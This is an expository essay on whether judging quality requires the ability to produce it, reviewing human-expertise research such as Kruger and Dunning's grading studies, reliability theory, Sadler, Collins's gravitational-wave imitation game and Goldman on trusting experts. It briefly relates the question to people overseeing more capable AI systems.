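# Does judging quality require the ability to produce it? Evidence from human expertise

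## What the question asks and how skill at judging is measured

People regularly judge work they could not have produced. Film critics do it, and so do coaches whose athletes have surpassed them. How well they do it is a question for the psychology of expertise, because in many fields the knowledge needed to produce good work looks much like the knowledge needed to recognize it.

In a well-known case from publishing in the mid-1990s, Nigel Newton, the founder of Bloomsbury Publishing in London, took home the opening chapters of a children's novel by an unknown writer, J. K. Rowling, and gave them to his eight-year-old daughter, Alice. In *Revealed* (Lawless, 2005), Newton recalled that Alice came downstairs an hour later saying it was much better than anything else, and that she nagged him for months to find out what came next. In a pencil note quoted in The Columbian's *Go behind the scenes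 of Harry Potter*, she called it "possibly one of the best books an 8/9-year-old could read". Eight other publishers had turned Rowling down, but Newton approved his editor's proposal to publish. He told Gumuchian (2022) that later sales exceeded 500 million copies.

This is weak evidence, because Newton tells the story himself, people repeat it because the book succeeded, and one success doesn't show how often Alice was right. She was also the age of the book's intended readers, unlike the publishers who rejected it, and sales measure popularity more directly than merit. But she did pick out those chapters without being able to write a novel.

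### Three separate questions

Discussions of such cases tend to conflate three questions. One is whether anyone who cannot produce a kind of work can judge it better than chance. A single solid demonstration settles that question for a given field.

Another question is whether better producers tend to be better judges. This correlation can exist even where the worst producers judge well above chance.

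Whether people can judge work better than they can produce depends on the work as well as on the judge. A weak chess player might rank beginners' games quite well but be unable to tell which of two grandmasters' games is better, and average accuracy across all the games would hide the difference. Anyone who must approve or reject the work of an AI system more capable than themselves is in the position of the weak player judging grandmasters.

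The best-known claim is mostly about whether better producers are better judges. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills that make a person competent in a field are often the same skills needed to evaluate competence in it, whether their own or someone else's. For example, someone who can construct a grammatical sentence has the skills to spot an ungrammatical one. On this dual-burden account, a lack of skill causes people to perform poorly and also keeps them from recognizing that they do. Kruger and Dunning wrote "often" and described a deficiency in judgement, so their account does not require unskilled people to judge at random.

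### Agreement and accuracy

Judging here means inspecting existing work and telling better from worse, or correct from incorrect. Producing means making the work oneself. To score a judge, a researcher needs a criterion, an independent standard for checking the judgement, such as an error the researcher planted in a text or a chess engine's evaluation of a move. Validity is how closely judgements agree with the criterion, and reliability is how closely they agree with one another, whether they come from different judges or from one judge seeing the same work again.

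In many fields, no outcome can show that a judgement is right. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) lists film reviews, instructors' grades and magistrates' sentences as examples. Researchers then usually rely on other judges' opinions, but Weiss and colleagues object that people may agree on poor answers.

Kruger and Dunning met this difficulty in a study of humour. They had eight professional comedians rate thirty jokes, treated those ratings as the standard of what is funny, and scored 65 Cornell undergraduates by how closely their own ratings followed it. They excluded one comedian whose ratings did not correlate positively with those of the other seven. This was reasonable, since a standard has to be consistent, but a student who shared the excluded comedian's taste would have been scored as a poor judge of jokes. The data could not show whether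 that comedian or the other seven had the better sense of humour, or whether the question had an answer. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged this "criterion problem" and moved on to logic and grammar, where test questions have definite answers.

Even perfect consistency does not show that a judge is accurate. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* describes how the British astronomer Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose measurements did not match his own. Later investigators found that observers differ consistently and measurably in how long they take to record a star's transit. An observer with a constant delay is therefore consistent but wrong every night. Because Maskelyne had used his own timings as the criterion, he could conclude from the mismatch only that at least one of the two men was wrong.

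Where a question has a right answer, judges who contradict one another cannot all be accurate, so low reliability counts against them. High reliability can come from shared knowledge or from a shared mistake, so a study in a field without an independent criterion cannot show that its judges are accurate.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

David Weiss and James Shanteau tried to get more out of judgements that nobody can mark right or wrong. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) they argued that an expert judge must do at least two things: respond differently to different items, and respond similarly to similar ones. Their index divides the first by the second:

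index = discrimination between items ÷ inconsistency on repeated items

It is named after both of them and the statistician William Cochran. Weiss and colleagues note that Cochran had earlier proposed a similar ratio for comparing response instruments.

When judgments are numerical, discrimination is the mean square between items, which measures how much a judge's average scores vary from item to item. Inconsistency is the mean square within items, which measures how much the judge's repeated scores for the same item differ. Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, each score three essays twice on a ten-point scale, without remembering their earlier scores.

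| Judge | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 4 | 6, 6 | 9, 8 | 12.5 | 0.33 | 37.5 |
| Ben | 4, 7 | 6, 5 | 8, 6 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 0.64 |

Both judges give an average score of 6. Ana gives different essays different scores, and her two scores for the same essay are close. Ben's two scores for the same essay differ more than his scores for different essays do. Random scores would give an index of around 1. Using a ratio matters because a judge can easily fake either consistency or telling essays apart if only one is measured. For example, a judge who gives every essay a 6 is perfectly consistent, but the scores are useless because they don't distinguish between essays.

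Ana's index would still be 37.5 if she had scored the essays by their length. Weiss and colleagues concede that a judge who consistently tracks an irrelevant feature will score high, so a high index is necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

Earlier studies had compared recognized experts with novices, which assumes that someone can already identify the experts. Weiss and colleagues instead tested the index on two tasks with known right answers. In one, twenty college students did addition and multiplication in their heads under time pressure and saw each problem twice. Their ranking by the index correlated at 0.46 with their ranking by average distance from the correct answers. In the other, twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine spots. The index used only how far the ball travelled, with no information about where the target was, and the two rankings still correlated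 at 0.68.

The samples are small. With twelve golfers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The putting result is also hard to use as evidence about judging. Weiss and Shanteau hold that evaluation is central to every skilled task; a golfer, for example, must judge the distance before striking the ball. But a golfer's score reflects both that judgement and the quality of the stroke.

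A simpler method did better on both tasks. When Weiss and colleagues ranked people by how close they came to the group's average answer, the ranking correlated with the accuracy ranking at 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for putting. They conclude that consensus can substitute for correct answers when people do the task reasonably well. It is uncertain whether untrained people judge difficult work that well.

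In practice, the index also requires judgements that a person can meaningfully repeat, and a juror who has already heard a recital cannot hear it again as if for the first time.

### What unreliability costs, and what averaging recovers

Reliable ratings are not necessarily valid, but reliability sets an upper bound on validity. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of measurement error, treats each rating as the sum of a "true score" and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores. It equals the correlation between two equivalent sets of ratings, so researchers can estimate it without observing true scores.

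A "true" score is the value that the average of repeated measurements approaches, even if that value is wrong. In an example from *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, students flip a coin and report their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. No single answer is right, but the average of ten is close. If the students all added a year every time, the average would still settle on one value, but it would be a year too high.

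Random error weakens any correlation that involves the ratings. The observed correlation between judgements and criterion equals the correlation that would hold without random error, multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. No correlation can exceed 1, so

validity ≤ √(reliability of the judgements × reliability of the criterion)

*Procedures in employment psychology*, an old handbook on testing workers, gives the bound and warns that foremen's ratings usually have low reliability. An investigator who uses them as the criterion can therefore hardly expect high correlations with test scores.

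If the criterion is perfectly reliable, judgements with a reliability of 0.30 can reach a validity of at most 0.55. If the criterion's own reliability is only 0.50, the limit falls to 0.39. An observed validity of 0.37 would then be close to the maximum and would not prove poor judgement.

Averaging several judges raises the limit. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the mean of n judges, each with reliability r:

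R = nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five judges with a single-judge reliability of 0.30, the panel's reliability is 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.68, and the limit on validity rises from 0.55 to 0.83. Each further judge adds less, with reliability reaching 0.81 for ten judges and about 0.90 for twenty. The formula assumes that the judges are equally reliable and that their random errors are independent. Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share, so a panel of five who all favour long essays will favour them more consistently than any one of them would alone.

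### What validity buys

A validity coefficient is easier to picture when someone uses the judgements to choose something. Suppose a person who cannot write a good short story rates five stories by other people and keeps the one they rate highest. Suppose also that ratings and quality are jointly normal, which means both follow the bell curve and expected quality rises in a straight line with the rating.

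The highest of five ratings lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen story's quality follows its rating only in proportion to the judge's validity, so the expected gain is

gain = validity × 1.16 standard deviations of quality

Someone who picks at random gains nothing on average, and a perfect judge gains the full 1.16 standard deviations. Kruger and Dunning had students grade one another's grammar tests in an experiment that gives two values in between. Grades given by the weakest students correlated with the true scores at 0.37, and those given by the strongest at 0.66. A judge with a validity of 0.37 gains 0.43 standard deviations, which raises the expected choice from the middle of the field to better than about two stories in three. With a validity of 0.66, the gain is 0.77, and the expected choice is better than nearly four in five.

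In this example, the judge picks a story that is better than the average of the five, even though the stories themselves have not improved and the judge still could not have written any of them. A less accurate judge can do as well by choosing from more stories. Picking the best-rated of 33 stories at validity 0.37 raises the quality of the chosen story as much as picking the best-rated of five at validity 0.66, if someone is willing to supply and read 33 stories.

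Pooling weak judges' ratings helps only to a limited extent. If judges with validity 0.37 agree with one another at 0.30, the mean rating of five of them has a validity of about 0.56, and the gain from choosing among five stories rises from 0.43 to 0.65. However many judges are added, the validity cannot exceed 0.68, barely above that of a single judge from the stronger group. This is because quality accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance in a judge's ratings (0.37 squared), while the judges have 30 per cent in common, so more than half of what they agree on is something other than quality.

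Selection can't yield anything better than the best work available, and it gains little when the works are similar in quality. The arithmetic also assumes that the judge is equally good at every level of quality. If someone's judgement fails on work above their own level, a respectable overall validity may come mostly from rejecting the bad stories, and their choice among the best two or three will be close to a guess.

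## Theories of why judging and producing share knowledge or come apart

If judging work requires everything that producing it does, people's judgement should become unreliable at about the level of their own work. If judging requires less, or requires something people can learn separately, they may be able to judge work well above their own level.

### The argument from shared knowledge

Kruger and Dunning argue that judging and producing go together in fields where knowledge alone makes a person competent. Their argument has two premises:

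1. To be good at grammar or logic is to know the rules and apply them. Someone who understands the rules of inference very well is by definition a skilled logician.
2. To recognize a correct answer, a person has to apply those same rules.

Together these give the dual-burden account, since someone who doesn't know the rules can't use them for either task.

Premise 2 isn't always true, even in mathematics. A pupil who has never learned to solve cubic equations can still use arithmetic to check that x = 4 solves x³ − 15x = 4, because 64 − 60 = 4, and to reject x = 5, because 125 − 75 = 50. The pupil would have more trouble judging whether 4 is the only answer, because trying whole numbers will never find the other two, which are roughly −0.27 and −3.73.

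Kruger and Dunning could accept this, because they claim only that the skills are "often" the same. Grammar suits their argument better, because a reader checking a sentence for mistakes has no shortcut like putting a number into an equation, and has to apply the same rule the writer should have applied. The amount of knowledge that judging and producing share therefore varies by task, and can differ even between two questions about the same equation.

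Kruger and Dunning make an exception for tasks that take physical skill as well as knowledge, where a person can have the knowledge and still perform badly. Their examples are coaches who understand basketball tactics and technique very well but can't dunk, and appraisers who judge fine calligraphy for a living but know they lack the steady hand and patience to produce it. In *Why we think we know more than we do*, a University of Michigan interview, Dunning said that performance and judgement are practically the same thing in logic but not in sports, where he knows he is a horrible golfer because he can see where his ball goes.

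Coaches and appraisers know a great deal about technique, but a golfer can tell that a shot was bad just by seeing the ball land in the trees. A complete beginner could tell that too, though not what was wrong with the swing. None of these examples shows that someone can gain a coach's knowledge without ever having played, since a coach who can't dunk may have played basketball for twenty years.

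### The argument from search

As the pupil with the cubic equation illustrates, judging might be easier than producing because a producer has to find a good candidate among many possible ones, while a judge only has to test the one at hand. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on whom to trust, gives the example of a doctor who must choose one medicine out of tens of thousands. The patient could never have made that choice but may be able to tell whether the medicine worked.

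If this is right, anyone who can judge can also produce by testing candidates one at a time, though this may take too long to be practical. Someone who can tell whether a combination lock has opened, and who needs five seconds per attempt, can open a lock with four dials in at most 14 hours. A lock with ten dials could take nearly 1,600 years. The person's ability to judge is the same in both cases, but it enables them to produce a solution only when the number of candidates is small.

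*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why recognizing a compelling story should be easier than writing one, and tests this on two small language models. Each model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and kept the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the selected stories with stories from a single attempt, and picked the selected ones more than half the time. This held even when the small model chose between only two drafts, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. Using their own judgement to select drafts thus gave the models better stories without making them better writers. However, the measure of quality was another model's judgement, and the models may share preferences that human readers don't.

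Producing by trial and error also requires a very accurate judge. Suppose only one of a million candidates is good, and a judge always accepts good candidates but also accepts one in a hundred bad ones. The judge will accept the good candidate along with about 10,000 bad ones. The same judge would look excellent when marking a pile of essays if half of them were good.

The search argument assumes that testing is easy, but it often isn't. Goldman mentions the engineers who first had to work out the steps for landing a spacecraft on the moon. They could not have tested every plan by flying it.

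Judges sometimes have to produce something themselves in order to test a claim or a piece of work. For example, someone might claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 up. The first forty values of n, 0 to 39, all give primes, but the claim is false because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone told to try 40 can confirm this in a minute, but a judge given only the claim has to search for the counterexample, as a producer would. Similarly, when an essay leaves out the best objection to its thesis, nothing on the page is wrong, so a reader has to think of the objection to see the weakness.

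How well the search argument holds depends heavily on the kind of fault in the work. A judge can often find a false statement by checking each statement individually, but finding an omission requires some idea of what better work would contain.

### Sadler on learning to judge

*Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989) discusses where people get their idea of quality. Teachers often see students fail to improve despite regular, accurate feedback, and Sadler set out to explain why. He argues that students cannot use feedback until they hold roughly the same concept of quality as their teacher. They must also be able to compare their work with that standard while producing it, and know some ways of closing the gap.

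On this account, producing good work requires judgement, because a writer has to judge each draft to improve it, but judgement alone is not enough. Sadler quotes the eighteenth-century poet William Shenstone: "Every good poet includes a critick; the reverse will not hold". Sadler's own example is a student who can recognize the theme of a novel once somebody else has named it but cannot find the theme of an unfamiliar novel. This fits the search argument, since the student can test a proposed theme but can't come up with one. Sadler adds that art critics and other connoisseurs can be highly skilled at appraising things they cannot make.

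His theory therefore allows for good judges who produce badly, but not for good producers who judge badly.

Students can't learn a teacher's concept of quality from a list alone. Sadler collected more than fifty published criteria for written work, from accuracy to voice, and many of them overlap. A teacher attends to a few at a time and notices the others only when the work violates them. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that teachers can use it more easily than they can put it into words. Sadler concludes that students learn it by assessing real work, including one another's, alongside someone who already judges well. He thinks non-experts can judge too, and remarks that even children constantly evaluate things and can often give reasonably sound reasons.

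He wants teachers to keep producing work. A teacher who only judges work can say that an essay falls short, but suggesting how to repair it takes some skill at writing.

Sadler claims that performers must monitor quality as they go. Live performance seems to conflict with this, because a pianist who thinks too deliberately about the mechanics of playing during a recital often plays worse, sometimes disastrously. Sadler answers, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, that the pianist monitors the playing without focusing on it. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because any good performance can then count as evidence of judgement that nobody observed. A fairer test would be to have good performers judge other people's playing.

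### Interactional expertise

Sadler's students produce the kind of work they learn to judge, but Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, holds that people can learn to judge a field without working in it, by talking at length with those who do. He and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) uses himself as the main example. He went to nearly every conference that gravitational-wave physicists held from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he thought he could make reasonable technical judgements. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, he said that people with interactional expertise can make judgements and inferences "on a par" with those who do the work.

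He tested this with an imitation game. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine other physicists in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes the test as one of fluency in the physicists' language. It measured fluency rather than judgment, since Collins answered questions and didn't evaluate anyone's work.

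A later version, in 2015, did include judging. Nine people answered eight new questions, and several groups marked the answers without being told who wrote them. The highest possible mark was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
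| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational-wave physicists gave their fellow specialists 8 points more than they gave the astronomers. Collins, who could not have done the specialists' research, gave them 10 points more. The social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone nearly the same mark. Collins later asked two physicists from another university, one in optics and one in particle physics, to mark the answers too. On average they gave the specialists 22 and everybody else, including Collins, 18. That 4-point gap is no larger than the gap in the marks from social scientists who merely knew Collins's work, and one of the two physicists marked almost at random.

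With so few markers and only eight questions, the smaller differences may be due to chance. But Collins's marking differed greatly from that of the markers without any background, which suggests that years of conversation had taught him to recognize a good answer. He had also answered the eight questions himself. Not all of his answers were right, but the gravitational-wave physicists marked them nearly as high as their colleagues' answers. He couldn't do the physics, but nobody asked him to judge a calculation or a detector. The result supports the idea that he shared much of the physicists' knowledge, and that people can acquire such knowledge without practising the field, but it doesn't show that someone can judge answers they couldn't have given.

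A changing field is a harder case for interactional expertise. One of the eight questions asked what sources of noise physicists would reduce by building a detector underground. Collins was confident that the physicists had all got part of this wrong. He believed the main reason for going underground was to escape small gravitational disturbances from moving air. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that the serious disturbances came from tiny ripples in the ground. He had marked correct answers down because he now went to about one meeting a year and had missed the change.

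Collins also lost track of the people in the field. Of 45 physicists who sent emails in the first two days after the 2015 detection, he knew only about 20, and he found it hard to judge how seriously to take the rest. He considers that judgment part of technical expertise. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a physicist who had claimed for decades to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. To outsiders it looked like a major discovery, but none of the physicists Collins asked had read it, because they had stopped believing Weber. Ignoring the paper saved them time, but people who skip papers because of who wrote them will also miss the occasional good one by someone with a bad reputation.

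### Judging the expert instead of the work

If even specialists rely on a colleague's reputation, laypeople have all the more reason to. Many of them will know that they need to. Kruger and Dunning note that most people realize they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, because they don't know enough to form even a wrong idea of how to do it. Goldman asks what such a person can do when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

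- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether further experts agree with one side
- what other experts think of the two, including their formal credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's record of being right

Goldman is cautious about using experts' arguments to judge between them, because laypeople often can't tell whether the premises are true and don't know the objections a specialist would raise. Laypeople can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, although a practised debater may give that impression without knowing more than their opponent.

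Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they have copied one another. If an expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, an undecided layperson who hears the expert endorse a claim should think it 80 per cent likely to be true. Endorsement by a second expert who is just as accurate and has worked independently raises that to 94 per cent. Endorsement by a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert says leaves it at 80 per cent. Goldman argues that a second opinion adds support only if the second expert is less likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong than when the first is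 right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. On either view, a layperson usually has little way of knowing how independent the experts are.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't. Laypeople can conclude this without understanding the method, and they can then give some trust to people a proven expert has trained or recommends.

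Weber is again a difficult case. Collins recounts that in 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that the planned interferometers were a waste of money because, according to his new theory, his own far less expensive type of detector made them unnecessary. A member of Congress could not have assessed the theory. Weber was a published physicist, and both he and the physicists who wanted the interferometers had something to gain. Most physicists in the field disagreed with Weber, but a layperson could not easily have told how independently they had reached that view. Weber's record was also hard for a layperson to judge, because it took specialists to decide whether he had ever detected a gravitational wave. Collins argues that decision-makers in a democracy have to go by the opinion of mainstream scientific institutions.

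In this case the institutions were right, and the interferometers detected gravitational waves in 2015. But laypeople could not verify this themselves, so members of Congress had to take the physicists' word for it.

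## Experiments on whether unskilled people recognize skill

If judging grammar takes the same knowledge as using it, students who do badly on a grammar test should also be bad at grading other students' tests. Kruger and Dunning tested this in the third of their four studies. The other three mostly measured how well people judge themselves, as did most later research.

### Grading other students' tests

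In the study, 84 Cornell undergraduates first took a twenty-question test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the student had to either judge that part correct or choose one of four rewordings to replace it.

Four to six weeks later, the 17 students who had scored in roughly the bottom quarter and the 19 in roughly the top quarter came back. Each received five tests completed by other students and estimated how many questions each test-taker had got right. The five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole class. Kruger and Dunning then compared the estimates with the true scores.

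| Graders | Their own average score out of 20 | Average correlation between grades and true scores | Total error over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quartile | 9.2 | 0.37 | 17.4 |
| Top quartile | 16.4 | 0.66 | 9.2 |

Total error is the sum of how far each grade was from the true score, in either direction. The weak graders were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong graders by about 1.8.

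The strong graders judged better, as the dual-burden account predicts, but the weak graders' average correlation of 0.37 suggests they had some ability to judge. With only five tests, a single grader who guessed could easily get a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, but the average for 17 guessing graders would rarely be above 0.25. The difference between the two groups is less certain. It only just reached statistical significance, so the true gap could be anything from almost zero to about twice the observed one. Leaving out the middle of the class also makes the gap bigger than it would be between two students picked at random.

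The total error measures how far a grader's marks were from the true scores, while the correlation measures how well the marks followed the differences between tests. A grader who gave every test four marks too many would have a total error of 20 but would still rank the tests perfectly. The spread of scores in the class suggests that a grader who gave every test the class average of 13 would have a total error of only about 11, without telling any of the tests apart. The weak graders had a larger total error than that. They were poor at judging how good a test was, but had some idea which tests were better.

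The weak graders had averaged 9.2 on their own tests, and the five tests they graded averaged about 13, so most of those tests were better than their own. They could therefore rank work above their own level to some extent, although they may have just spotted the one or two worst tests and guessed about the rest.

The graders then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated where they stood in the class. Students in the top quartile raised their estimate from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their true position at the 89th. Kruger and Dunning think these students had assumed everyone else found the test as easy as they did, and learned otherwise from the grading. Students in the bottom quartile, who were really at the 10th percentile, put themselves at the 61st before grading and at the 65th after reading five tests that were mostly better than their own.

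### Ten minutes of logic training

The grading result is a correlation, so it can't show that knowing grammar made people better graders. The weak graders may have been careless on both occasions. In their fourth study, Kruger and Dunning changed what people knew and measured the effect on their judgement.

In one experiment, 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles known as Wason selection tasks. For example, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. The rule doesn't say what must be behind an odd number, so turning over the 7 is a tempting mistake.

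Students in the bottom quartile solved 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test such rules, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quartile, untrained students marked 3.5 of their ten answers correctly, and trained students marked 9.3 correctly. Trained students in the top quartile marked 9.9 correctly.

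Because the training was assigned at random, it must have caused the improvement. This is good evidence that knowing how to solve a problem also helps people judge solutions. It doesn't show that people must be able to solve a problem to judge solutions to it. Testing that would require teaching students to recognize a good solution without teaching them to find one.

The two scores are also less informative than they look. Tossing a coin for each answer would give an average score of five out of ten, so the untrained students did worse than chance. They had probably used the same wrong rule to solve the puzzles and to mark them. And since nearly all the answers in this group were wrong, students who marked every answer as wrong without reading it would have averaged 9.7. The trained students had clearly stopped believing in their old answers, but the task could hardly test whether they could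 tell a good answer from a bad one. Having them mark a mix of right and wrong answers from other people would have tested that much better.

### Tests of skill that were already tests of judgement

A more basic problem with using these studies to compare judging with producing is that their tests of competence mostly measured judging. In the humour study, Kruger and Dunning measured competence by how well students rated jokes, without asking them to write any. The grammar test asked students to recognize correct wording that was already on the page. Students then rated their own ability to "identify grammatically correct standard English", which is also judging. The selection task came closest to producing, but students only picked from four cards.

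The grading result therefore shows mainly that people who judge sentences well in a test also judge them well when they grade. A student who writes faultless English by ear but gets confused when choosing between five versions of a phrase would have counted as incompetent, while one who spots every mistake in a printed sentence but makes plenty in their own essays would have counted as competent. The studies had no way to identify students like these, who could show whether people can judge good writing without being able to produce it, or the reverse.

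### The dispute about self-assessment

The paper is famous for a different finding, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Across the four studies, students in the bottom quartile scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The top quartile slightly underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning concluded that unskilled people can't see how badly they have done because they lack metacognition, which here means the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

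Critics reply that the same pattern appears even if everyone has equally little insight. Suppose all the students in a class are rather optimistic and have only a faint idea of where they stand. Each one guesses a percentile of 65, plus a tenth of the difference between their true percentile and 50. A student at the 90th percentile guesses 69 and is 21 points too low. A student at the 10th guesses 61 and is 51 points too high. This formula fits two of the studies remarkably well:

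| Group | True percentile | Guess from the formula | Students' actual guess about their test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning, bottom quartile | 12 | 61 | 62 |
| Logical reasoning, top quartile | 86 | 69 | 68 |
| Grammar, bottom quartile | 10 | 61 | 61 |
| Grammar, top quartile | 89 | 69 | 70 |

People's guesses about their own rank bunch together because they depend only weakly on true rank, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection that regression explains their results, and answered that regression alone would make the top and bottom groups equally wrong. That is true, but people also tend to rate themselves above average, which makes the guesses more accurate at the top and less accurate at the bottom.

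Luck on the test makes the pattern stronger. Suppose two students are equally good and both expect to score 13, but one is lucky and scores 15 while the other scores 11. A researcher who sorts them by score will find that the "weaker" student overestimated and the "stronger" one underestimated. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) call this double-dipping because the researcher uses the same score to sort people and to check their guesses.

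*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a study by Feld and colleagues, who sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and then compared their predictions with their results on a new exam. The Dunning-Kruger effect shrank somewhat but survived. This method deals with luck on the exam, but McIntosh and Della Sala reply that regression to the mean occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, so guesses that follow ability only loosely will produce it even if ability is measured carefully.

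Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the misjudgements. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*, found them in real-world settings and when people had incentives to be accurate. In one study, the weakest teams at a college debating tournament thought they were winning nearly 60 per cent of their debates but won 22 per cent. This doesn't rule out the statistical explanation, because a team can try hard to be accurate and still be optimistic.

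The training experiment is harder for the critics to explain. After training, students in the bottom quartile cut their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression to the mean doesn't predict this difference, so a lack of knowledge can keep people from seeing their mistakes. But it may account for only a small part of low scorers' tendency to overestimate themselves.

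None of this undermines the grading result, because that result doesn't depend on the graders' opinions of themselves. If luck had put some students in the wrong quartile, the two groups would have been more alike than their scores suggested, and the experiment would have underestimated the difference in their grading.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A single guess about a total score is a poor measure of insight because it can be right by accident. Researchers learn more by asking people how confident they are after every answer, as McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) did in *Skill and self-knowledge*.

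They began with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can do a task that offers two options. A person who guesses has a d′ of 0. If they don't favour either option, a d′ of 1 means about 69 per cent correct and a d′ of 2 about 84 per cent. From the confidence ratings, the researchers then calculated meta-d′, or metacognitive sensitivity. This measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It is the d′ that would produce confidence ratings this informative in someone who made perfect use of everything they knew. Dividing one by the other gives

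metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′

Suppose Cara has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6, while Dev has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8. Cara's confidence is a much better guide to which of her answers are right. But both have an efficiency of 0.8, so Dev knows less than Cara but uses what he knows just as well.

In the experiment, 151 students and graduates solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid with one shape missing and two candidates to fill the gap. The researchers used 48 puzzles to measure skill and a separate 90 to measure everything else, so that no answer counted toward both. As usual, less skilled people overestimated their rank more. Sensitivity rose with performance (a correlation of 0.66), but efficiency didn't (−0.13, which is compatible with zero). The poor performers were also less confident than the good ones, as they should have been.

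McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed to the link between skill and overestimation. Performance itself accounted for nearly all of the link, and the metacognitive factors had a weak effect in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that this refutes the dual-burden account.

The experiment counts heavily against the claim that poor insight causes the overestimation. But it supports the part of the account that matters for judging work, which is that people who know less are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers call this finding "relatively uninteresting", because someone who doesn't know the answer will find it hard to say whether their answer is right. That is fair as psychology, but anyone relying on Dev to find mistakes will get worse verdicts than they would from Cara, however efficiently he uses his knowledge. Participants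 also only had to choose between two finished solutions to each puzzle, so their "performance" was again a kind of judging.

The largest study of the question has not settled it. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths gave logic and grammar quizzes to two groups of more than 3,500 people and compared models of how people estimate their own scores. Mazor and Fleming (2021), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect revisited*, describe the study as a large-scale replication combined with computational modelling. According to Dunning, the best model assumed that poor performers are worse at judging whether their answers are correct, as in his theory. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that this model fitted slightly better, but note that the difference was only noticeable at the extremes of ability and disappeared when the results were plotted by quartile. Both accounts can be correct, since poor performers may be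 worse at judging their answers and this may explain little of their overestimation.

Dunning also cites a class of 95 medical students who practised resuscitation. An expert examiner failed 36 of them, but only three realized they had failed, and only 17 did after watching a video of themselves. The result after the video is striking because the students only had to judge a finished performance. But if every student had assumed they passed, 59 would have been right, so the figures may partly reflect optimism that good and bad students share.

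In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) combined 18 ability tests that members of a British birth cohort took at ages 5, 10 and 16, which should reduce the influence of luck on any one test. They found that self-assessments followed ability more closely among more able people. This is evidence against the assumption that everyone has equally little insight, at least about how clever they are.

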